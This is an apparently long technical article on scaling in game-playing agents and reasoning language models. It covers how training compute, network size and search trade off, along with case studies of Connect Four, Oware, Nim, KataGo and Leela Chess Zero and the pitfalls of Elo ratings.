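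The training axes also measure different things. The Hex axis counts all training compute from the network's random initialization. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that OpenAI's axis covers only the reasoning training, which comes on top of pretraining. A tenfold increase along that axis can therefore add little to total training compute. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning grows from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, and the total rises by about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

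The break-even point rises with the amount of reinforcement learning already done. The shares here are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning cuts the tokens per answer to a third. Going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute saves compute overall once the less-trained model would have used about 14% of the pretraining compute on answering. Going from 100% to 1,000% does so only once that figure passes 13.5 times the pretraining compute. Ord says that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so the smaller increase is easy to justify and the larger one is much harder.

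The experiment closest in design to Jones's uses pretraining instead of reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) compares checkpoints saved while OLMo-2-32B, an open language model, was learning to predict text. The test used arithmetic word problems with misleading reasoning added. The experimenters appended "Wait" to the model's output up to twice to make it continue. For each target number of correct answers, they plotted each checkpoint's training compute against the test-time compute it needed. Later checkpoints needed less test-time compute, as in Hex, but the paper's description of the result doesn't give a rate of exchange between the two.

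They estimate training compute as 6nt and test-time compute as 2nw, where n is the number of parameters, t the number of training tokens and w the number of words generated. By these estimates, one training token takes as much compute as three generated words. If training on an extra trillion tokens saved 500 words per question, a made-up figure, the compute saved would equal the extra training compute after 6 billion questions.

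### Where the exchange breaks down

In Hex, a well-trained agent without search can match a less-trained agent that searches. Some reasoning models behave differently. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compares Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version trained to reason at length. The general model did not catch up even with 256 samples per problem, so extra sampling did not replace the training over the tested range. As the reasoning model was allowed less and less text, its accuracy fell back to the general model's level, so much of what it gained from training was the ability to make use of a long answer.

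Ord finds a similar pattern in two Anthropic models. At the same answer length, the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly ahead of Sonnet 3.6, from which it was probably derived. But it could benefit from answers about 30 times as long, and most of its advantage came from those longer answers. Training and test-time compute can therefore be complements as well as substitutes. More training lets a model reach the old accuracy with fewer tokens, as o3 did, and it can also make additional tokens worthwhile. Fits by Khatri and colleagues even show a higher asymptote when the model is allowed to write longer answers.

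Larger models don't necessarily reason more briefly either. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained by DeepSeek on the outputs of its R1 model. When the models added up lists of numbers, the probability of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. The characteristic length of this decline grew from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Correct answers used more text on longer problems, but the amount did not depend systematically on model size.

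This is weaker evidence against an exchange than it may seem. Adding up a list of numbers in writing takes at least one step per number, so there may be few steps to cut. The five models also learned from the same source, so they may have learned to write at similar length. The experiment varied the number of parameters, whereas Jones's exchange rate concerns training compute.

Longer reasoning can also stop helping or do harm. Laber and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy on mathematics and logic problems fell, or rose and then fell, as the reasoning grew longer. The added length may not be the cause, because hard problems tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones. A fair test holds the problem fixed and changes how long the model may work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that well-allocated test-time compute can let a small model outperform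 a larger one on difficult problems, but that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

### Rules and a trained value estimate

Tree search in Hex has two advantages that sampled reasoning usually lacks. First, the search uses the game's exact rules, so every position in the tree follows from the moves before it, and every finished game has a definite winner. Second, the network estimates the value of unfinished positions, so the search can drop a bad line early and use its remaining nodes elsewhere. A language model can make a false step in its reasoning and continue from it, because nothing rules the step out. *o1 a technical primer* describes o1 as having no explicit search algorithm, only a kind of search within its written reasoning that it learned through reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not confirmed this. DeepMind's AlphaProof is closer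 to Hex, because it searches for proofs that a program can check step by step.

Without a checker, a common way to use many samples is to take the most frequent answer. This works only if the right answer is the most frequent one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among thousands of samples will almost always be wrong, which is worse than taking a single sample. A perfect checker would find a correct answer among 16 samples from the same model 99.7% of the time.

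In OpenAI's results for o1, extra test-time compute helped much more on AIME than on a set of difficult science questions. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000 samples. The last step changed both the number of samples and the way of choosing among them, so its gain can't be attributed to the scoring model alone. On the science questions, the vote among 64 raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions the score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but 64 times the compute produced no improvement in biology.

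Results from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, show more cleanly how much selection helps. For each problem, OpenAI generated many candidate programs with a version of o1 trained further on programming, and could submit 50 of them. Choosing them with test cases and a learned scoring function earned 213 points, while choosing at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection, because the contest's grader identified the correct programs.

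*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a solvable mathematical model. In that model, extra compute can go to more training examples or to more candidate answers, from which a reward model picks one. More candidates help more when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. Otherwise, more training can help more. The exchange rate between training and test-time compute for a reasoning model therefore depends on the quality of the selector that picks its answers. In Hex, the selector is the value estimate, which the agent learns in the same training run as its moves and which improves along with them.

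## Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers: when network size sets the limit

Jones varied the depth and width of the Hex networks together, which makes it hard to find a simple rule for how strength depends on size. Neumann and Gros (2022) kept the depth and training settings fixed and changed only the width. In Connect Four and Pentago, strength rose smoothly with network size until the agents reached perfect play. In Oware and checkers, which they later examined more closely, the largest networks were weaker than medium-sized ones.

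### The training runs

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. In Pentago, players place marbles on a 6×6 board, try to make a line of five, and end each turn by rotating one quarter of the board. The rotation allows up to 288 turns from one position, compared with seven in Connect Four. But Pentago games are shorter, lasting about 17 turns on average, compared with 25 in Connect Four.

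Neumann and Gros used fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each network had two shared hidden layers, followed by a separate hidden layer for each of its two outputs, the move probabilities and the value estimate. All hidden layers in a network had the same width, between 4 and 256 units. The number of connections between two hidden layers grows as the square of the width, so the networks' parameter counts span several orders of magnitude.

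Neumann and Gros trained each agent for 10,000 optimisation steps, with 300 search steps per move, and repeated every configuration with six random seeds. They computed Elo ratings from matches within pools of 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. They took most settings from OpenSpiel's example code and deliberately left them untuned. They adapted only one setting to each game, the turn after which agents stop choosing moves partly at random.

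### Three exponents

Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters and, along the compute frontier, with the logarithm of training compute. Playing strength therefore follows a power law in each.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength against network size, α_N | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Strength against training compute, α_C | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best network size against training compute, α_opt | 0.62 | 0.63 |

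The size exponent applies to agents that have trained until they stop improving. Among these agents, a network with twice the parameters is 2^0.88, or about 1.84, times as strong and wins about 65% of its games against the smaller one.

The compute exponent of 0.55 applies along the frontier, where the network grows with the budget. Doubling the compute there adds 0.55 × 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 66 Elo points, a much smaller gain than in Hex. The agent with twice the compute is favored by 2^0.55 = 1.46 to 1, for an expected score of 59%.

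The third exponent follows from the other two. Let N_opt be the network size that makes the best use of a training budget C. Along the frontier, strength γ is proportional to C^α_C. Now assume that every agent on the frontier has reached about the same fraction of the strength it would have after unlimited training. Then γ is also proportional to N_opt^α_N, and setting the two expressions proportional to each other gives

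N_opt ∝ C^(α_C/α_N).

The ratio is 0.55/0.88 for Connect Four and 0.55/0.87 for Pentago. The assumption of a constant fraction could easily fail, so the formula needed testing. Neumann and Gros took the slope from the ratio, fitted only the constant in front, and compared the resulting line with the networks that actually lay on the frontier. The line fit well for both games.

With ten times the compute, the best network is 10^0.62, or about 4.2, times larger. A fully connected network needs computation roughly proportional to its number of parameters to evaluate a position, so the larger network can also evaluate about 10/4.2 = 2.4 times as many positions.

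The frontier consists of the strongest agents, so lucky seeds could have influenced it, but the exponents barely changed when Neumann and Gros averaged the ratings over all six seeds. Hyperparameter tuning is a bigger concern. They warn that better settings could shift the exponents, as happened with language models when a later study corrected the learning-rate schedule used for the first estimates.

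Neumann and Gros used one batch size and one learning rate for every network, but the best batch size can change with compute. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents without tree search on two single-player games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. For every tenfold increase in compute, the best batch size, which sets how much experience goes into each update, rose about 2.5-fold in Starpilot and 1.8-fold in Craftax. If board games behave similarly, Neumann and Gros's largest networks trained at a disadvantage, and tuning the settings for each network might give higher exponents.

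Zheng and colleagues also found power laws for the best network size, with exponents of 0.44 and 0.43. In those games, when total compute grows tenfold, the best network needs only about 2.7 times as much compute to run, and more of the increase goes into experience. The agents' Elo ratings rose by 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would correspond to strength exponents of 0.60 and 0.56. The similarity to 0.55 may mean little, because the agents never played each other. Zheng and colleagues ran each pair of agents on the same levels and counted the higher score as a win, so the spread of ratings depends on how noisy the scores are.

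### Stopping before the curve flattens

An agent on the compute frontier is still improving. As in Hex, a small network leads at small budgets until a larger one overtakes it. Beyond that budget, training the larger network from the start produces a stronger agent for the same compute, so the small network drops off the frontier before it stops improving. Neumann and Gros found that their Connect Four agents kept improving significantly after that point.

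Training a network until its strength levels off therefore wastes compute, if the goal is the most strength per unit of training compute. A plateau can mean that the network is too small for the budget, and it is weak evidence of how far the agent is from perfect play. Going by the exponents, ten times the compute adds about 220 Elo points if the network grows with the budget, and close to nothing if it all goes into a network that has already converged.

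The reverse mistake is to stop a run too early and conclude that a larger network doesn't help. In Connect Four and Pentago, larger networks were stronger than smaller ones after the same number of self-play positions, but they needed more positions in total to reach the frontier. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess system trained for 2.5 days on a single eight-GPU machine. When the developers moved to a larger network, it regained the strength of the smaller network it came from but did not surpass it in the training time available. They leave further scaling as an open question, which seems right, because a run that ends soon after the switch can't show whether the larger network would improve with more training.

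### Checking the top plateau against solvers

In both games, Elo rises with network size but levels off for the largest networks. All these agents trained for the same number of steps with the same settings, so a limit set by the training recipe could also have caused the plateau.

In Connect Four, games against a solver show that the line bends at the network size where the agents come within 10 Elo points of the solver, which means an expected score of about 49% against it. Neumann and Gros left the agents beyond the bend out of the fit because including them would have made the exponent look smaller than it is.

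Perfect play is harder to check for in Pentago, because no practical perfect player was available for the whole game. The benchmark was instead the strongest trained agent, with ten times the usual search. Its first moves were restricted to those listed as optimal in a 4-terabyte database of solved positions, which covers play up to the eighteenth turn. Since an average game in training lasted about 17 turns, many games would end before the benchmark had to choose moves without the database. The largest agents came close to the benchmark's level, so the plateau in Pentago also looks like perfect play, though the evidence is a little weaker.

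As in Hex, games against a perfect opponent can't rank weak agents, and several Connect Four agents never beat the solver. Neumann and Gros therefore built a ladder of weakened solvers, ranging from one that always chooses good moves to one that plays at random. When they recalculated the ratings using only games that involved a solver, the size exponent barely changed, so the power law does not depend on agents exploiting one another's similar habits.

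The plateau also means that in Connect Four, a developer with more compute loses its lead once a competitor has enough compute for perfect play too. Fogelson and colleagues treat game performance as a measure with no upper bound, on which a developer whose compute grows exponentially faster never loses its lead. That holds along the straight part of the curve, where playing strength follows a power law.

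### Were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero too small?

Neumann and Gros extended their line for the best network size to the amounts of compute DeepMind used to train AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They took the network sizes from DeepMind's papers and the training compute from other researchers' estimates. Both systems' networks are far smaller than the line predicts. If the line applied to these systems, DeepMind could have trained stronger agents with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger.

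They suggest only as a possibility that DeepMind's networks were too small. Go, chess and shogi have larger boards and many more moves, and nobody had measured whether the best network sizes for these games follow the same line. A smaller network may also be the better choice when time per move is short. DeepMind's training curves are nearly flat for a long stretch at the end, which is consistent with networks that were too small but could have other causes.

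DeepMind's networks were also convolutional rather than fully connected, and this difference may weaken the comparison more than the others do. In a fully connected network, each parameter is used in one multiplication per evaluation. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole board, so on a 19×19 Go board most of its parameters are used in 361 multiplications each, and running it takes far more computation than running a fully connected network with the same number of parameters. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues measure the size of their convolutional networks by computation per observation. On that measure, AlphaGo Zero's network would move up by a factor of about 361 relative to the small fully connected ones, which is more than the estimated shortfall. It is not known which measure of size determines the best allocation, so the extrapolation justifies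 little more than trying larger networks.

### Frequent positions come first

The 2022 study does not explain the clean power laws in Connect Four and Pentago. In their later study, Neumann and Gros looked for the cause in Zipf's law, which describes how often words occur in a text and also holds for positions in self-play. When they ranked the positions from most to least common, frequency fell roughly as 1/n^a, where n is the rank and a is between about 0.8 and 1.0.

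The branching of the game is enough to produce this power law. In an idealised game where every position offers seven moves, each leading to a new position, random play reaches the opening position in every game, each of the 7 positions after one move in one game in 7, and each of the 49 positions after two moves in one game in 49. The least common of these 57 positions therefore has a frequency of about one over its rank, and the same holds at every later depth. The frequencies in this game fall in steps, but the rules of a real game and a trained agent's tendency to favour some moves smooth the steps into a line. Human games of Go, which AlphaZero-style agents are not trained on, show a similar exponent.

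Zipf's law matters because of the quantisation model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain scaling in language models. It assumes that a network learns separate small tasks in order of frequency and that each takes a fixed number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then learns the N/c most common tasks. If the frequency of the nth most common task falls as 1/n^a, with a above 1, the tasks the network has not learned have a total frequency proportional to N^−(a−1), so its error falls as a power law in size.

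The order of learning agrees with this theory. Neumann and Gros used a Connect Four solver to label positions with their true values and measured the error of each agent's value estimates. The error was smallest on the most frequent positions and grew steadily as positions became rarer, and larger networks had smaller errors. Frequency seems to matter more than difficulty here, because the agents were most accurate on the positions that took the solver longest. The most common positions come early in the game, when most moves are still to be played, and the solver's computing time fell exponentially from common positions to rare ones.

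A result in their 2022 study fits the same pattern. The study tested agents on positions reached by random moves, again labelled by the solver, and found that the error in value estimates hardly depended on network size and even increased for the largest networks. Random play leads mostly to positions that skilled players seldom reach, so an agent could gain hundreds of Elo points without improving on them. Error on a fixed test set, the standard measure of progress in language-model pretraining, predicted playing strength in Connect Four poorly when the test positions were unlike those in skilled play.

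The theory explains the slopes less well. Its formula requires *a* > 1, but the measured values across all four games run from 0.75 to 1.05, and most of them would give an error that doesn't fall as a power law. Positions also aren't separate tasks, because what a network learns about one carries over to others. The error grew smoothly with rank, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump. Neumann and Gros say that a full theory connecting position frequencies to Elo is still missing.

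They do have some evidence that frequencies affect the exponent. After training, they varied how randomly the agents chose moves in matches, within a range where the chance of playing an optimal move stayed constant. The size exponent changed along with the frequency curve. They interpret this as a causal effect, which seems justified for matches. But the experiment altered only the positions that trained agents met in matches, so it doesn't show that the frequencies during training produced the power law.

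### Oware and checkers: larger networks that play worse

Oware is a sowing game played with 48 seeds in twelve pits. A player picks up all the seeds in one pit, drops them one by one into the following pits, and captures seeds when the last one lands in the right place. The first to capture 25 wins. For small and medium networks, strength rose with size as in the other games. The 2022 study found exponents of 0.75 for size and 0.37 for compute, though the agents were still improving when training stopped. Beyond a certain network size, ratings fell sharply, and checkers agents later showed the same decline.

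The training recipe limited the original agents, although the limit appeared as a maximum useful network size. A larger network can represent every strategy a smaller one can, so a lack of capacity can't explain why adding size stopped helping. Perfect play can't explain it either, because Oware agents trained with different settings surpassed the peak of the original curve.

In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that the input format caused the failure in Oware. Their Oware networks received the number of seeds in each house as an integer, whereas the networks for Connect Four and Pentago received only zeros and ones. Large networks had failed in a similar way on a toy problem with numerical inputs, but stopped failing when each new network had to beat the current one before generating training games. AlphaGo Zero had used this requirement, but OpenSpiel did not include it.

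The later study offers an explanation based on how the number of possible positions changes during a game. In Connect Four and Pentago, pieces only accumulate, so the number keeps growing and each late position is rare. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces, so the number first grows and then shrinks, and many games pass through the same few endings. For example, one king of each colour can be placed on a checkers board in only 992 ways. Some of these endgame positions come up almost as often as common openings.

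In Oware, nearly all of the hundred or so most frequent positions are openings. Soon after that rank, late positions suddenly make up more than 80% of the total, and the value error of all but the largest networks jumps by up to a factor of ten. Smaller networks are accurate on openings and poor on endings. The largest networks are much better on endings but worse on openings, and the loss matters more than the gain. Near the end of a game, few moves remain, so the tree search can find the best one even with poor guidance from the network. In the opening, the search can't reach the end of the game and depends on the network's estimates.

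The largest networks learned the openings at first. In the largest Oware agent, the error on early positions fell, levelled off, and rose again late in training, while the error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that the error rises because the correct value of an opening position changes during training. An opening position is roughly balanced between random players but may be a win for one side between strong players. The value of a position with three seeds left hardly depends on how strong the players are. Earlier research found that training on changing targets can leave some of a network's units permanently inactive, which would reduce its effective size.

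On this account, a small network that forgets the openings relearns them, because they are the most frequent positions and it lacks the capacity to fit much else. A large network has already fitted thousands of late positions whose values don't change. Its overall error stays low even if its openings are wrong, so training does little to correct them, and the network can remain stuck.

The measured errors support the part about forgetting, but the rest is a hypothesis. Removing all late turns from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware, which counts against the simplest form of that hypothesis. Neumann and Gros think the positions that crowd out the openings may overlap only partly with those late turns. Their analysis also omits positions that occurred only once in training, which are most of the distinct positions. In checkers, the shift from openings to endings is more gradual,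 so the link with falling strength is harder to see.

A drop in performance with size can also be temporary. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size did not rise steadily with the compute budget, and that the trend reversed between 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 operations. They connect the reversal to ray interference, in which progress on one part of a task shapes the agent's experience in a way that holds back learning on other parts. Their fitted laws still gave accurate predictions for much larger runs. A researcher who had seen only the budgets around the reversal could have mistaken it for a limit.

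### Nim: a simple rule that self-play misses

An AlphaZero-style agent can stall on complicated games like Oware and checkers, but also on Nim, which a few lines of code can play perfectly. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A winning move leaves an even number of ones in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the first four already satisfy this rule, so the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

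Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The value network distinguished winning from losing positions about 90% of the time on five heaps, a little over 60% on six, and about 50% on seven, which is no better than chance. The seven-heap agent's Elo rating stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training. Even when it ran more than four million simulations from the opening position, its search gave two of the winning moves only around 1% of the visits each.

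Seven-heap Nim has just 645,120 positions, so its size is not the obstacle. Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Removing one counter can reverse the value of a position, and if any heap is hidden, the others provide no information about who is winning. In Go, a player who sees most of the board can usually make a fair guess. A network that improves by learning partial patterns has few useful ones to learn in Nim.

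The researchers replaced the neural network with lookup tables on the five-heap game. The tables found the best move about twice as often as the network had, but were no better at judging who was winning. The researchers also tested a version in which each player has separate heaps, which removes parity from the game, and the agent learned it within ten rounds. The best move in that version is always to take a single counter, so the comparison is less informative than it seems.

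Zhou and Riis did not search widely over network designs and settings, and they don't claim that AlphaZero-style agents can never master Nim. Changing the input alone may help. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a demonstration of Riis's later work, compares a network that receives only the current position with one that also receives the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn to answer the opponent's last move, which is easier than evaluating the whole board from scratch.

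## Go and chess at full size: plateaus broken by new networks

Nobody has solved chess or 19×19 Go, so when an agent's rating stops rising, no solver can show how many mistakes it still makes. Developers can only change something, such as the network's size or design or the training method, and see whether the rating rises again. Two open-source projects, KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess, have done this for years and published many of the results. DeepMind's earlier runs are better known but varied fewer of these factors.

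### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights. The first network had 20 residual blocks, each of which adds the output of two convolutional layers to its own input. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The second network had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days on 29 million games, about six times as many. Each evaluation took about twice as much computation, so the second run used roughly twelve times as much compute for self-play.

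The book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the first network's peak at over 4,000 Elo, and the second reached 5,185. DeepMind made the second network larger and also trained it for longer, so the higher rating doesn't show that the first had hit a limit. Silver and colleagues also rated the networks at different speeds, giving the first 0.4 seconds per move and the second 5 seconds.

AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, a similar program that had started from human games. That lead predicts a score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games in a direct match, which supports the ratings at the top of the scale. Without search, the 40-block network was rated slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015.

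One plateau in the same study has a fairly clear cause. DeepMind trained another 20-block network to imitate human games. It was stronger than the self-play network at first, but levelled off at about 3,500 after some 40 hours, while the self-play network kept improving. Both had the same architecture, so size can't explain the difference. The imitating network predicted professionals' moves more accurately (54% against 49%), but it had reached a recipe ceiling because it was trained to play like humans rather than to win.

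The long, nearly flat end of the 40-block curve is harder to explain. DeepMind's networks may have been too small, as the Connect Four results suggest, but the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may also have contributed. In DeepMind's published schedule, the learning rate falls to a hundredth of its starting value after 600,000 steps. The 40-block run lasted 3.1 million steps, so for about four fifths of it each step changed the network very little. Separating the two explanations would take a second 40-block run with a different schedule.

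AlphaZero showed that a change of method could still improve play. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it scored above 55% in a test match. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated one network continuously, using training batches twice as large. It beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points.

### KataGo: larger networks before a stall

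*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which learns by an improved version of the AlphaZero method. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about one fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. Both programs used 20-block networks, and part of the saving came from extra training targets. As *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains, KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. These predictions aren't used to choose moves, but they let the network learn more from each game than it would from the result alone.

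The project's next run lasted 157 training days, from December 2019 to June 2020. KataGo's published history of the run gives ratings for several network sizes, all measured at 1,200 visits per move. A visit is one simulation of the tree search. The zero point of the ratings is arbitrary.

| Network | Rating when a larger network took over self-play | Highest listed rating after further training |
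|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks | −280 (day 1.75) | 300 |
| 15 blocks | 512 (day 7.5) | 935 |
| 20 blocks | 1,293 (day 38.5) | 1,645 |

None of these networks had reached its limit when a larger one replaced it. They gained another 350 to 580 points from further training, partly because the larger networks were by then generating better games for them to learn from. In the forum thread *KataGo V1.3*, the developer announced that KataGo would move to 30 and 40 blocks while the 20-block network continued training. KataGo changed sizes for the same reason that small networks drop off the compute frontier in Hex and Connect Four.

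By day 117, the 40-block network was rated 1,687 and the 20-block network 1,529. Doubling the depth therefore added 158 points when both networks searched the same number of positions. But the deeper network takes about twice as long to evaluate each position, and each doubling of speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 points, according to the website of KataGo's later public run. If that estimate applies here, the deeper network had almost no advantage at equal thinking time, and may have been slightly weaker.

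### A four-week plateau and the learning rate

After day 117, the 40-block network stopped improving. Its next ratings were 1,698, 1,680 and 1,690, the last on day 145. The 30-block network stayed around 1,650 over the same period. Someone who saw only these ratings could have concluded that both networks had reached their capacity.

The developers then cut the learning rate by a factor of 3.5, and later by another factor of 2. Within twelve days, the 40-block network rose to 1,919 and the 30-block network to 1,908. The larger network's gain of 229 points means the new version would score about 79% against the old one. The developers were also experimenting with data from outside the run during these weeks, but they attribute the large gains to the learning rate cuts.

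A high learning rate helps a network learn quickly but makes its weights keep overshooting their best values. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle, which improves the network quickly but slows later learning. A project that plans to keep training therefore has good reason to keep the rate high and accept a weaker network for now. When KataGo's developers uploaded a network with a new design in 2023, they warned that it might not be as strong yet because they had kept its learning rate far higher than any other network's.

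The plateau also looks longer in days than in compute. Adding up the GPUs in use gives about 4,900 GPU-days by day 117 and 6,200 by day 145, an increase of only 27%. Between days 15 and 117, compute had grown elevenfold while the best rating rose from 959 to 1,687, or about 700 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, another 27% would have added about 70 points. The run was therefore about 70 points behind its trend when the developers lowered the learning rate, and the gain that followed was three times that.

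The slope of 700 is higher than the 510 in Hex, but the two aren't directly comparable. KataGo's later networks were larger and so used more compute for the same number of visits.

Network size may also have mattered. The 20-block network had plateaued too, at around 1,540, and it gained only 106 points when the developers lowered its learning rate. The comparison is not quite fair, because they cut its rate fourfold in total and the larger networks' rate sevenfold. Still, the 40-block network finished the run 274 points ahead of it, more than the estimated gain from its extra thinking time.

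### KataGo's later networks

In November 2020, KataGo opened a public run in which volunteers contribute self-play games. They had supplied about 95 million by the spring of 2026. The project moved to a 60-block network in January 2022. The next important change was a network released in January 2023 with only 18 blocks, in a new nested design. The developers judged it about as strong as the 60-block networks and faster to run.

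In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, a user reported testing a version of this 18-block network against the strongest 20-block one at 400 visits per move. It won 92 games, drew 1 and lost 7, a lead of roughly 440 Elo points. The two networks also differed in training, so not all of the lead comes from the new blocks. Block counts are also a poor measure of size across designs, because a nested block contains more layers than an old one.

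The project followed with a larger, 28-block version of the new design in May 2024. It ran about as slowly as the old 60-block networks, but in early tests it was stronger than the 18-block version even at equal thinking time. In March 2026, a contributor trained another network with the same 28-block layout, mostly on the project's existing games, using a different optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights). The KataGo project called the new network strong and recommended it for general use. A larger 40-block network from the same source followed in April and became the project's strongest reliably rated network.

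Later in 2026, KataGo released a design based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play at essentially the same speed. The size of the gain is unclear because the notice gives no ratings and the company has a commercial interest in the improvement.

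### Leela Chess Zero: from convolutions to transformers

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that switched from convolutional networks to transformers. A convolutional layer combines information from a small neighbourhood around each square. With the usual 3×3 filters, information moves one square per layer, so connecting opposite corners of a chessboard takes seven layers. This local structure suits Go, where many important relations are between neighbouring points, but in chess a bishop or queen can cross the whole board in one move. Silver and colleagues noted in 2017 that chess was probably less suited to their network for this reason, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the same reason for replacing convolutional networks.

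In a transformer, an operation called attention lets each square draw on information from every other square in a single layer. It gives each pair of squares a score that determines how much one affects the other. Ordinary attention doesn't account for where the squares are, so the designers have to add that information. Leela's version compresses the whole position into a short summary and uses it to adjust the scores, so the same part of the network can follow long-range moves in the opening and king moves in the endgame.

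Leela's developers improved the design over several generations, and Srdja's *Lc0 Blog Post* quotes the project's account of four of them. The second and third mainly changed how the network handled attention and its input, and only the fourth doubled the model's size.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer of 191 million parameters to a convolutional network of 195 million that Leela had used in tournaments. When each network played its most probable move without search, the transformer's rating was 2,374 and the older network's was 2,096. The transformer also needed about 40% less computation per position. With search and equal thinking time, it led by 105 to 112 points, depending on the time limit. For comparison, Stockfish, usually the strongest chess engine, gained about 46 points between two versions developed 14 months apart.

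The lead is smaller with search partly because the search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), an older convolutional Leela network was rated 2,292 when it played its most probable move and 2,858 when it searched with 400 simulations. An engine's rating can therefore plateau even when its network improves.

The two networks had almost the same number of parameters, so size doesn't explain the gain. But the older network may have trained on different games and with a different schedule. Monroe and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment, where they trained several transformers of about 4 million parameters on the same games for the same number of steps. They changed only how the network represents the relations between squares. The network using Leela's method was rated 83 points higher than the one using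 the simplest method, with a margin of error of 18 points on each rating. A version with about 60% of the computation matched the simplest method.

### Draws hide differences in chess

How strongly draws compress the Elo scale depends on how common they are. If a share d of games ends in draws and the stronger player wins k of the others for each one it loses, its expected score is

E = d/2 + (1 − d) · k/(k + 1).

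Frequent draws reduce the Elo lead a stronger program can show. A program that wins four times as often as it loses leads by 241 points if there are no draws, 108 if half the games are drawn, and only 21 if 90% are. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish was about 100 points, the largest possible in a match with 72% draws. In shogi, where AlphaZero drew only two games against the champion program Elmo, its 90 wins and 8 losses correspond to a lead of about 400 points.

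*Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post on AlphaZero, rates the program's achievements in Go and shogi above the one in chess, based partly on the rating gap between the program and the best humans. Draws make comparisons of this gap across games unreliable, because the same number of points can represent different amounts of progress in each game.

The problem grows as chess programs improve, since most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, which is an expected score of only 57%, yet it won four times as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is two games from the same opening with colours swapped. Stockfish 19 gained up to another 44 points and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

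The Leela matches show the same effect when the players have more time to think. Monroe and colleagues started the games from unbalanced openings, which make draws less likely. At the shortest time limit, the transformer won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. With four times as long to think, it won 779, lost 190 and drew 1,031. Its Elo lead fell from 112 to 105, although its ratio of wins to losses rose from 3.8 to 4.1. A chess scaling curve can therefore flatten because both players make fewer losing mistakes, even if the stronger player wins as large a share of the decisive games as before.

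### Weaknesses that a pool of similar agents misses

Go has few draws, but its ratings can be inflated because most come from games between networks that learned in the same way. KataGo's networks play only one another, and its developers warn that their ratings may be somewhat inflated as a result. DeepMind included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its calculations to avoid unrealistically high ratings.

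*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an opponent trained solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. While searching, the opponent could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The most effective attack exploits KataGo's failure to protect a group of stones that forms a closed loop. By then, KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times what it had needed to surpass ELF OpenGo.

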